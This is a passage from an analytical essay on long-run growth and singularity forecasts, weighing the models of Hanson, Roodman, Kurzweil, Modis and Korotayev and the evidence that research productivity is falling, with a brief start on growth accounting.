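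AI could restore the feedback loop between wealth and innovation, because money can buy more AI researchers even though it no longer leads to more people. Alexander thinks hyperbolic growth could then resume. Open Philanthropy gave at least a 10% chance that AI would drive world output to grow 30% a year at some point this century, and at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the economy would be doubling only about every 50 years.

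### Hanson's separate eras

Growth might also have accelerated in jumps. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), using estimates of world output over two million years. He fitted the estimates with three eras of exponential growth, each at its own constant rate. In his fit, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry.

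World output grew about 250 times faster in the farming era than in the hunting era, and about 140 times faster again in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would make output double every week or two. Hanson suggested that such an era might begin within the next century, though he regarded the evidence as weak.

Hanson's forecast of another jump in growth is weak, partly because it extrapolates from only two earlier jumps and partly because it uses an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached. His model treats the present as a mixture of farming and industry, still speeding up towards the full industrial rate. World output has grown at about 3% a year since 1900, which means a doubling every 23 years. With that figure, industry is only about 40 times faster than farming, and another jump of the same size would give a doubling time of seven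 months. That would still be extraordinary, but changing this one number in the fit moves the forecast from weeks to months.

The invention of farming and the industrial revolution each happened only once, but in Hanson's model each raised the growth rate for the rest of its era. A sceptic who rejects extrapolation because past acceleration came from unrepeatable changes must therefore also show that no similar change is coming.

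Two years earlier, Hanson had used a different method and reached a later date. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argued that an economy has a slow mode, in which people's impatience limits how much they invest, and a fast mode, in which the world's wealth is the limit. He measured how close the world was to the fast mode by the ratio of the share of capital that goes into making more capital to the share of the returns that investors keep. This ratio rose from 13% in 1750 to 68% in 1995, and the fast mode begins as it nears 100%. Extending the trend gave a transition in roughly a century and a half.

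Part of that rise came from faster population growth, which Hanson put at 0.4% a year in 1750 and 1.4% in 1995. If we keep his other 1995 figures but use today's population growth of a little under 1%, the ratio falls to about 57%. So this trend too relied on population growth that has since slowed. Hanson thought a single technology could bring the fast mode sooner only if it made almost every kind of capital more productive, because whatever it didn't improve would become a bottleneck.

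### Roodman's equation

The economist David Roodman returned to the idea of a single accelerating process in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), with a more careful treatment of chance. Without its random part, his model is:

g = s · y^B

Here g is the growth rate, y is the level of output or population, and s is a constant. The exponent B determines the shape of the curve:

- At B = 0, growth is exponential.
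- At B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to the level, as in Kremer's model and very nearly in the doomsday equation.
- Between 0 and 1, the growth rate rises more slowly than the level, but output still reaches infinity at a finite date.

For world output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at about 0.55. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a factor of about 1.46, so the next doubling takes about 68% as long. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only about three times as long as the first.

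Roodman's model lets random shocks carry forward, because a plague or an unusually good century changes the starting point for all later growth. Earlier studies mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated each estimate's distance from it as a separate error. His model gives a range of possible futures, and the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

The model fits the last two centuries poorly, first underestimating output and then overestimating it. When Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10% chance of output as high as the world reached by 1820. The industrial revolution was thus somewhat larger than the model predicted, though a one-in-ten result is not decisive.

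Since 1960 the model has instead overestimated growth. Growth of 3% a year for 60 years multiplies output about sixfold. With B at 0.55, that increase should have raised the growth rate from 3% to about 8%, but the rate did not rise at all. Ignoring random shocks, a path that reaches infinity in 2047 would also have required growth of about 6.5% in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate.

Roodman did not treat the date as a literal prediction. He argued that anyone who gives even a small probability to a model of this kind should consider extreme growth more likely than conventional forecasts do. He also noted that the expected value of future output in his model is infinite. But that result comes entirely from the part of the curve where the formula can no longer apply, so we cannot use it to decide how much weight extreme outcomes deserve.

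### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether growth had accelerated steadily before the industrial revolution. He first objected that estimates of ancient population are often little better than guesses, noting that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by as much as 15%.

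For AD 1, the doomsday formula gives a world population of about 95 million, while the estimates that the US Census Bureau has collected range from 170 million to 400 million. When a curve matches one set of such estimates to within 7%, most of the uncertainty is in the estimates themselves.

Garfinkel also ran a regression on population estimates up to 1700 to see how the growth rate depended on population. He found an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes zero, so the estimates are compatible with exponential growth, but also with substantial acceleration.

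His alternative is that the industrial revolution was a single transition, in which energy, transport, education, institutions and research changed over a few centuries. Part of the population surge after 1500 came from maize and potatoes, which spread to the rest of the world after contact with the Americas. Garfinkel called this a flukey one-off event, though one could also see it as a result of better ships. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that most papers on long-run growth also describe a structural change around the industrial revolution that raised growth once. In one of them, firms switch to methods that need less land when technology makes those methods profitable.

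Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to the level, so that B = 1, but any B above 0 leads to a singularity. Roodman also wanted an explicit model of the random errors, because without one we cannot say how much better one curve fits than another. He was still open to the idea that growth had accelerated in episodes, and he took seriously the possibility that all the episodes are over.

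But Roodman thinks that growth in episodes would not make a singularity much less likely. If each era grows over a hundred times faster than the last, Hanson's model also leads to explosive growth, since output could double in seconds in the era after next. This requires new eras to keep arriving, and Roodman said he knew of no simple theory that would produce them.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the same exchange, thought the ancient data were more informative than Garfinkel did. Suppose output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, far more than anyone believes. So growth must have sped up at some point between early farming and 1700.

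Christiano conceded that this depends heavily on the figure for AD 1. If output only doubled between then and 1500, the same reasoning implies a 100-fold increase over the previous 10,000 years, which is much easier to believe. Estimates of world population rise about 40-fold over that period, from roughly 4 million to 170 million. With this slower growth after AD 1, his argument is very weak evidence against constant growth, though it rules out constant growth if we accept the other set of figures.

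### Can the data tell a curve from a few jumps?

The two accounts differ most before 1500. On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate rises gradually through the farming era, while in Hanson's account it stays about the same. To tell them apart, we would need growth rates for separate millennia, and the estimates are not good enough for that. If the population really doubled in a thousand years, but the figures at the start and end could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the measured change could be anything from a 4.5-fold rise to a fall of about 11%. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to AD 1500.

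Records improve after 1500, but both accounts include a surge then, so the better records do little to show which is right. Garfinkel thought the two were at least comparably plausible. That seems right for the period before 1900, and the evidence from Kremer's five regions only slightly favours a continuous loop.

The record since 1900 is much more reliable, and it is evidence against any hyperbolic curve that continues without a break. The strength of that evidence depends on how we measure time. Open Philanthropy argues that 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out another acceleration, because growth also slowed for a thousand years after AD 1 before picking up again. That earlier pause was far longer in years, but output doubles about five times in 120 years at 3% growth and only about once in a thousand years at the farming era's pace. If acceleration depends on how much the economy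 has grown, as it does in Roodman's equation, the recent pause is about five times as long as the earlier one.

Five doublings without acceleration would be surprising if the old loop were still running, but we should expect them if that loop broke when richer families stopped having more children. In that case, they are weak evidence about an economy in which AI does the research.

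## Lists of milestones and the law of accelerating returns

World output stopped accelerating around 1960, but Ray Kurzweil argues that technology has kept speeding up. He measures it by the time between major inventions and by the price of computation, and he explains both with what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set it out roughly like this:

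1. Evolution, whether biological or technological, uses the methods from one stage to create the next.
2. So progress feeds on itself, and its rate grows exponentially.
3. As a technology gets more effective, people put more resources into it, so the exponential growth itself speeds up.
4. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but a new one then takes over.

Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every ten years, so the 21st century would produce about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (Smooth doubling gives closer to 15,000. He seems to have applied each decade's final rate to the whole decade.) But progress in this general sense has no unit, so the figure means little without a way to measure progress. According to the critical book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil treats the law as proof that the singularity is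 inevitable, but two charts are weak evidence for such a strong claim.

### Modis's milestones

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, plotted major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows how long it took for the next to follow. Both are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The points lie close to a straight line. The next event came two billion years after the origin of life, but 14 years after the personal computer. Kurzweil says the line doesn't depend on his choice of events, because 15 lists from other sources produce the same line, only thicker.

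Those lists came from Theodore Modis, the critic of singularity predictions who fitted an S-curve to internet adoption. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that he gathered 302 events, looked for dates around which they clustered, and merged each cluster into a single milestone, which left 28, from the Big Bang to the internet. He acknowledges that only 12 of the lists were independent. He also says that he supplied the dates for one list that had none, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that a third was a biology professor's class assignment.

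Modis turned the dates into a measure of change by assuming that all milestones are equally important, and defining a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. So if the gap between milestones halves, the change must have doubled. By this measure, change grew roughly exponentially from one milestone to the next.

Modis fitted an exponential to these figures, but also the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of an S-curve, because he believes that natural growth never stays exponential. The bell-shaped curve fitted slightly better, which he called a weak argument. The two curves give very different forecasts for the next five milestones:

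| Milestone | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

In the exponential forecast, each gap is less than half as long as the one before, so infinitely many gaps fit into a finite time, as with Chalmers's generations of machines. By 2022 a new milestone would arrive every six days, and infinitely many would arrive within another year.

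The exponential forecast has failed, since nobody could name five events since 2009 that each matter as much as the internet. The S-curve forecast is harder to judge. If modern AI is a milestone and dates from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it arrived 13 years later than the exponential forecast predicted and 11 years earlier than the S-curve forecast did. It came 27 years after Modis's date for the internet, compared with 45 years between his milestone for DNA and the transistor and the internet. So milestones have not clearly become rarer. But this is only one interval, and under the S-curve forecast the gaps lengthen only after 2033. Another milestone before then would be strong evidence against the S-curve forecast.

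Modis's narrower forecasts are easier to check. His ceilings for internet use and for transistors on a microprocessor both proved too low. He expected the number of transistors to rise less than eightfold from its 2012 level before levelling off, but Nvidia's largest graphics chip went from about 7 billion in 2012 to 80 billion in 2022, an elevenfold rise. He was right to expect a slowdown, since the number doubled about every three years over that decade, compared with every two years under Moore's law.

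### Two lists and nearly the same curve

The Russian researcher Andrey Korotayev noticed that Kurzweil had misdescribed his own chart. Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, but Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that Modis's milestones fit a hyperbola almost perfectly:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

As in the doomsday equation, the term in brackets is the time left until the singularity, which here falls in 2029. Two thousand years before that date, milestones arrive about once every thousand years, and two hundred years before it, they arrive about once a century.

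Korotayev then did the same with a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" by the physicist Alexander Panov. Panov and Modis worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources. Panov relied mostly on Russian scientists and Modis only on works in English. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. Yet Panov's list gave nearly the same formula as Modis's, with a constant of 1.886, an exponent of 1.01 and a singularity in 2027. Each curve accounts for more than 99.8% of the variation in its list.

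Korotayev had doubted both lists, but their agreement persuaded him to take them seriously. He still does not expect an explosion. World population stopped following its own hyperbola decades before the predicted date, so he thinks a date like 2029 roughly marks a turning point, after which change slows down. Other methods give different dates. Panov's own calculation put the singularity in 2004, and Sergey Grinchenko's, from a similar series of events, put it in 1981.

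### Why such lists point to the present

People know more about the recent past and describe it in finer detail. Suppose that a writer therefore picks events 800, 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 years before the time of writing. Each is half as far back as the one before, so the gap to the next event is always half the distance to the present. On Kurzweil's chart these events form a perfectly straight line. They also fit this formula exactly:

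milestones per year = 2 / (year of writing − t)

This is almost the same as Korotayev's formula, including the constant of about 2 and the exponent of about 1, but it follows entirely from the spacing. A writer could have made such a list in 1900, and another could have made one in 2000:

| Years before writing | List made in 1900 | List made in 2000 | Years to next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1100: first universities | 1200: compass in Europe | 400 |
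| 400 | 1500: printing, voyages to America | 1600: telescope, experimental science | 200 |
| 200 | 1700: first steam engines | 1800: steam-powered factories | 100 |
| 100 | 1800: electric battery | 1900: electricity, radio, cars | 50 |
| 50 | 1850: railways, telegraph | 1950: transistor, structure of DNA | 25 |
| 25 | 1875: telephone | 1975: personal computer | not yet known |

Both lists produce the same straight line. Extending the shrinking gaps in the older list gives infinitely many milestones by 1900, and doing the same with the newer list gives infinitely many by 2000. The telegraph and the telephone are missing from the newer list because, a century later, they look like part of a single age of electricity.

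Modis's clusters do contain this kind of merging. One milestone, dated to 1900, covers modern physics, radio, electricity, cars and aeroplanes. Another combines the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared, with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which together span more than 200 million years. In an afterthought, Modis wondered whether there was any acceleration at all. He wrote that people's greater awareness of recent events would alone be enough to explain the pattern.

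In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised the same doubt about his own list, in which the gaps between notable events over 40,000 years seemed to shrink towards zero. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), he put the point of convergence at about 2040. He also suggested that people and history books generally give equal amounts of memory to periods that get exponentially longer further into the past.

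The writer Kevin Kelly argued in his online book, The Technium, that any chart of this type has its singularity "now". Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that he meant the word as a metaphor drawn from the horizon around a black hole, past which it is hard to see, and not from a point of infinity. That clarifies the term, but it doesn't explain why the chart would have pointed to a different date if he had drawn it a century earlier. In 1909, Henry Adams, who had proposed a law of acceleration in 1904, calculated a date for a singularity. According to Korotayev, one version of his calculation gave 1921, 12 years away, and another gave 2025.

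Korotayev's best argument is that the two lists are independent. But Russian and Western scholars can share a habit of describing recent times in more detail, even when they use separate sources. If two lists with few events in common give the same curve, the curve depends very little on which events are listed. Kurzweil treats this as support for the chart, but we should also expect it if the curve comes from the way people make lists.

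The close fit is also less impressive than it seems. The gap after an event can never be longer than the time from that event to the present, so no point can lie above a diagonal line on the chart. When the axes cover ten powers of ten, an error of a factor of two or three is hard to see. The exact date of the singularity depends on the last few milestones, because moving it from 2000 to 2029 barely changes the fit for an event two million years ago.

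Change may still have accelerated. Stone tools stayed much the same for hundreds of thousands of years, and the growth of world output did speed up. But real acceleration and selective memory produce the same chart, so we can't tell them apart without a list that applies the same standard of importance to every century.

### Computing power across five kinds of hardware

Kurzweil's chart of computing prices does not have this problem, because it has a definite unit and ordinary calendar dates. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, on 49 machines from the 1890 US census onwards. This figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. He fitted this formula:

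calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling time in the formula falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and four months in 2100. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate grows exponentially. He acknowledges that it never reaches infinity.

Kurzweil explains the curve with a simple model in which computers help people to design better computers. In his equations, this feedback produces only ordinary exponential growth, the borderline case from growth theory in which the returns parameter r is exactly 1. The acceleration comes from a separate assumption that spending on computers also grows exponentially. Spending on computers cannot outgrow the economy forever, so the acceleration in Kurzweil's model depends on a boost that must eventually run out. The true value of r may even be below 1, given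 how much more research effort it came to take to sustain Moore's law.

*Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog post with a version of the chart that runs to 2016, still describes the curve as a double exponential. A rough check against a later product suggests that computing power kept growing exponentially but the doubling time stopped shrinking. For 2022, the formula gives about 5,000 trillion calculations per second per $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale that year for $1,599, performs about 83 trillion per second, or 52 trillion per $1,000. This is about a hundredth of the formula's value, and counting the less precise arithmetic that AI programs often use would close only part of the gap. Measured from the formula's value for 2000, the card represents a doubling about every year and a half.

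Still, a century of exponential growth is remarkable because no single technology produced it. Engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil uses this succession to answer people who say exponential growth always hits a limit. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but thought the cascade of S-curves would continue and the physical limits of matter and energy would not constrain growth this century.

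Modis suspects that the whole cascade forms one large S-curve. If it does, he expects new generations to follow one another quickly near its start, slowly in the middle, and quickly again near the end, so a rush of new products could mean that a technology is nearly exhausted. He applied this idea to Microsoft Windows, taking the long-lived Windows XP as the midpoint and expecting the whole process to end by the late 2020s. Windows 10 then went even longer without a successor than XP had. Applying his rule requires knowing the midpoint, which is hard to identify until long after it has passed.

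The limits of one technology do not show that the whole trend is about to end, but four successful changes of hardware are weak evidence that the next will succeed. If each change had only an 80% chance of arriving in time, four successes in a row would still happen about 41% of the time. Kurzweil also could not tell from the chart what the next technology would be. In 2001 he thought three-dimensional circuits were the obvious successor and suggested that engineers might build them from carbon nanotubes. Chipmakers now stack some chips in layers, but nearly all computers still run on silicon.

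## Counts of inventions and measures of research productivity

A long list of milestones produced a forecast of slowing progress, whereas much shorter lists had seemed to show progress speeding up. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005) took 7,198 important events in science and technology since the Dark Ages from a reference book and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The result, which he called the rate of innovation, peaked in the 19th century and fell throughout the 20th. His fitted curve peaks in 1873, at about 16 events a year per billion people, and in 2024 falls below three, the highest rate of the Dark Ages.

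Huebner used a bell curve because he assumed that technology has an economic limit, beyond which inventions may be physically possible but cost too much. From the area under the curve, he estimated that the world had reached 85% of this limit by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038. These percentages depend heavily on the shape he chose, because a bell curve always falls back towards zero and so implies a limit even if the real rate is about to level off. Modis also expected a limit, but according to *A dark age of Innovation?* (Nova, 2005), he foresaw a long, slow decline rather than the rapid one Huebner foresaw.

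Dividing by population is a bigger problem. Everyone can use the same invention, so the pace of technology depends on the total number of inventions, and Huebner acknowledges that the 20th century had more of them than the 19th. Multiplying his formula by the world's population gives about 21 events a year in 1873, 41 in 1980 and 23 in 2024. In the Dark Ages, when the world had perhaps 250 million people, three events per billion people meant fewer than one event a year. Even if his projection for 2024 was right, the world was producing about 30 times as many inventions a year as in the Dark Ages.

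Huebner argued that dividing by population, if anything, makes the 20th century look too productive, because people had also become richer and better educated. That strengthens his claim that each invention now takes more resources. But the number of inventions per year can still grow if total resources grow faster than the resources needed per invention.

His choice of events is also questionable. Reason's *Creative Accounting* calls the list subjective. Huebner argued that a subjective list is still useful if its compilers apply the same standard throughout, but he also pointed out that this one has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions. Such entries exaggerate recent innovation, so he thought the true decline was steeper. The list may also be biased in the other direction, because nobody in 2004 could know which inventions of the 1990s would matter.

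To avoid relying on one list, Huebner also counted patents granted to US residents per head of the US population. In his data, this rate peaked in 1916. It had fallen by half by 1985, according to Reason, but was back to three-quarters of the peak by 1999. Huebner saw a bell curve with an upswing at the end, but the bell curve did not hold for patents because the upswing continued. US residents received about 167,000 patents in 2019, or about 500 per million people, which is above the peak of less than 400 on his chart. The rise may only mean that companies have become more willing to patent what they invent.

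### Measuring research productivity

Economists have studied the same problem with better data on what research costs. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here means the percentage growth that each researcher produces. When it falls, growth stays constant only if the number of researchers keeps rising.

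Bloom and colleagues mostly measured the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of college graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. This method gives less weight to less talented researchers if they earn less. The table shows some results from an earlier version of the paper (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017).

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
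|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
| Cancer deaths, all publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Cancer deaths, clinical trials only | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
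| Heart disease deaths, clinical trials only | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues used total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by more labour, skills or capital. Its growth rate fell by less than half, so most of the 41-fold decline in research productivity comes from the rise in research effort. But totals can mislead if the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, because each product may then have as many researchers as before, and each researcher may be just as productive. They therefore looked at individual products too.

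Crop yields grew by about 1.5% a year, while research effort rose several-fold. Corn, soybeans and wheat all followed this pattern, but cotton's research productivity rose by about two-thirds if research on pesticides and other crop protection is included.

In medicine, research productivity was measured as years of life saved per publication about a disease. Between 1985 and 2006, the years saved per 100,000 people by each published cancer trial fell from more than eight to just over one. However, researchers may now publish more papers from the same amount of work, which would make them look less productive on this measure. The data on new drugs avoid that problem because they use spending and official approvals. Research productivity for new drugs fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, so that by 2014 it was 5-fold lower than in 1970.

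The evidence from individual companies is weaker. *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), a Stanford University summary, reports that research productivity declined at more than 85% of the listed companies in the study. The average fall was about 10% a year, so the same growth took about 15 times as many researchers as 30 years earlier. But the study inferred the companies' output of ideas from growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and revenue per worker, all of which can change for reasons unrelated to research.

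### The arithmetic of Moore's law

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. Research effort was 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971. Taking the 1971 effort as one unit, each unit produced 35% growth in 1971 and about 1.9% (35% ÷ 18) in 2014. If each unit had remained as productive as in 1971, the growth rate would have reached 630% a year by 2014.

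The factor of 18 depends on which research we count. It falls to 8 if we count only each company's semiconductor research, as estimated from its patents, and rises to 347 if we count only Intel's research. The Intel figure is misleading because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and grew partly by taking over work that other companies had done.

Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over these 43 years, so on average each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before. If companies had kept research at its 1971 level, the ideas equation implies that counts would have doubled only about ten times by 2014, with growth slowing from 35% a year to 9%. The other doublings came from expanding research faster than the economy grew, which companies cannot do forever. If research effort eventually grew by only 1% a year, transistor counts would grow by about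 5% a year and take more than 13 years to double.

So Moore's law was steady only because of a boost that must end, which supports the objection to extrapolation. But the same figures look very different for a feedback loop in which technology supplies the researchers. If we set λ at 1, the returns parameter r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the yearly rate at which research productivity falls:

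| Measure | Yearly growth | Yearly fall in research productivity | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 35% | 6.8% | 5 |
| Crop yields, seed research only | 1.5% | 6% | 0.25 |
| Crop yields, with crop protection | 1.5% | 4% | 0.4 |
| US economy, assuming 1–2% productivity growth | 1–2% | 5.1% | 0.2–0.4 |

A feedback loop accelerates if r is above 1. Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold while transistor counts rose roughly three-million-fold, which implies an r of about 5. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated despite the fall in research productivity. The true r may be lower, because chipmakers also benefited from advances in fields such as materials science that other people paid for, but even the Intel figure gives an r of about 2.6. For crops and the wider economy, r is far below 1. Evidence that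 research is getting harder everywhere is therefore not enough to determine whether automated research would speed up or slow down. That depends on how fast the technology improves relative to how fast research gets harder.

### Disputes over what counts as an idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result for chips depends on the definition of an idea. Chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. If each idea added a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, each researcher would have become about 64,000 times more productive. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* similarly questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that their definition is convenient, and that it might be more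 accurate to ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Percentage growth is the right benchmark for extrapolating technological trends. Even if ideas in the everyday sense are as easy to find as ever, an exponential trend slows if each new idea adds a smaller percentage improvement.

Guzey and colleagues also object that the benchmark changes from field to field. Bloom and colleagues count years of life in medicine because life expectancy has risen linearly, yet they use percentages for crop yields, which have also risen linearly. This makes the decline in research productivity for crops look only slightly steeper. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, so a constant yearly gain would only have halved the percentage growth rate, while research on corn seeds rose 23-fold.

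In another exercise, Guzey and colleagues turn the 18-fold rise in chip research into a fall by half. They start by counting only semiconductor research. They then assume that half of it had nothing to do with putting more transistors on a chip, that talented people leaving for other fields made the average researcher four times less productive, and that bureaucracy made research twice as hard. They offer this only as a hypothetical, and they think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant. The exercise shows that we don't know very precisely how much research productivity declined.

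The criticism of total factor productivity is stronger. Total factor productivity fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip went from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose 16%. The measure also misses most of the value of free products such as Wikipedia. But for research productivity to have stayed constant, true growth would have had to rise 23-fold since the 1930s, and no plausible measurement error is large enough to account for that. A more likely problem is that records from the 1930s leave out many inventors who worked outside formal laboratories, in which case research effort rose less than recorded.

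Patents are a more direct count of ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes a 2025 paper in which the economist Teresa Fort and her colleagues linked census records of US companies to their patents. The average company's patents per dollar of research had risen by 50% since 1977, though the figures vary too much to be sure of any increase. Companies also produced three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar. A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The telephone and the typewriter score highly on this measure.

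Asterisk concludes that research is as productive as ever and that markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth. It cites evidence that the average company's productivity has grown as fast as before, but that less productive companies have gained market share from more productive ones. The abstract of Fort and colleagues' paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), reports a fairly steady link between growth in a company's patents and growth in its labour productivity. That fits Asterisk's explanation if inventive companies still benefit from their inventions but no longer win as many customers from their rivals.

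If this is right, research productivity for the whole economy has fallen less than Bloom and colleagues thought, and better competition could bring back some of the lost growth. But this explanation cannot account for the chip results, because transistors are counted on the chip itself, whoever buys it. It is also unclear whether a patent represents the same amount of progress as it did in 1977.

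### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Another way to judge ideas is by how later researchers cite them. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, did this for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that when a discovery replaces older work, later authors cite the discovery and stop citing what came before it. They scored each paper or patent like this:

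score = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

- a is the number of later works that cite it but none of its references.
- b is the number that cite both it and its references.
- c is the number that cite its references but not it.

A disruption score of 1 means that a work completely displaced its predecessors, and −1 means that later authors always cite it alongside them. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field, and patents showed a similar decline from 1980. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant from year to year, and the average fell because researchers published far more work that was less disruptive.

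Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced much of the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so b and c are both zero and the paper scores 1. Such gaps are more common in older records. Suppose papers with listed references have always scored 0.02 on average, but references are missing for 30% of old papers and 5% of recent ones. The overall average then falls from 0.31 to 0.07, a drop of 78%, without any change in the research.

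Park and his co-authors replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains when they exclude works without references. But reference lists have also grown longer, which makes later authors more likely to cite a paper's predecessors and so lowers the paper's score. The decline may therefore be partly real, but its size is too uncertain for it to add much to the evidence from research spending.

### Explanations for the decline

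The simplest explanation is that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. If so, we should expect a lasting slowdown within any one field unless research effort keeps growing. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips may have fallen so fast because the industry expanded research so quickly, which used up the easier ideas sooner.

New fields could make up for falling research productivity in older ones, as in Kurzweil's cascade of technologies. Bloom and colleagues accept that research productivity may fall in individual fields without falling across the whole economy. They use economy-wide figures to show that new fields have not made up for the decline, but these figures are the most exposed to measurement problems.

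In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005), the economist Benjamin Jones proposed that the problem is how much researchers must learn before they can discover anything new. As knowledge accumulates, they train for longer, specialise more narrowly and depend more on teams. He later found that inventors' age at their first patent and the size of research teams had both risen.

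Longer training alone cannot explain a large decline. A researcher who starts at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of a career. Narrow specialisation would have to account for most of the decline, perhaps because nobody on a team knows enough to connect ideas from different fields. The burden of training and specialisation will keep growing as long as people do the research, but AI could reverse much of it. A developer has to train a model only once and can then run many copies, whereas every new scientist has to learn the field from the beginning.

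Worse institutions could also explain the fall in research productivity, if researchers spend more time on paperwork or funders avoid risky projects. Such a slowdown need not be permanent, since governments and companies can reform institutions, though each reform might be a one-off boost. But research productivity fell in private chip companies, in crop research with both public and private funding, and in medicine, so a cause specific to universities or public grants could not explain all of the declines.

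People may also want fewer inventions as they grow richer. *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), an online post about Huebner's paper, suggests that innovation naturally levels off as technology meets people's needs. This idea is hard to reconcile with the steep rise in research spending, but it might explain why some inventions add less to measured growth.

If the decline is mostly a measurement error, there may be no slowdown to explain. This is more plausible for the whole economy than for chips, where the product and much of the research spending are well documented. *Draft for comment*, an essay on Bloom and colleagues' paper, argues that even a real decline need not stop growth. For decades, the number of researchers rose fast enough to make up for most of the fall in what each one achieved.

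Better tools can help whatever caused research productivity to fall, but a single improvement doesn't help for long. Research productivity in chips halved about every ten years, so a tool that made every researcher twice as productive would offset only about a decade of decline. Tools would have to provide another doubling every ten years to keep research productivity constant, and improve even faster to make growth accelerate without more researchers.

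## Growth accounting: how much past growth came from changes that happen once

Growth continued in the 20th century despite falling research productivity, because countries kept adding researchers. They also kept more children in school and opened skilled jobs to more people. Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much each of these changes contributed, and so how much past growth came from changes that cannot continue indefinitely.

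Robert Solow set out the method of growth accounting in 1957. Suppose output per hour rises 3% in a year. If machines and buildings per hour of work also rise 3%, and their owners receive a third of national income, economists credit capital with one point of the growth. If better schooling makes workers 0.6% more productive, and wages make up the other two-thirds of income, schooling accounts for 0.4 points. The remaining 1.6 points are growth in total factor productivity, which covers everything from new inventions to better management.

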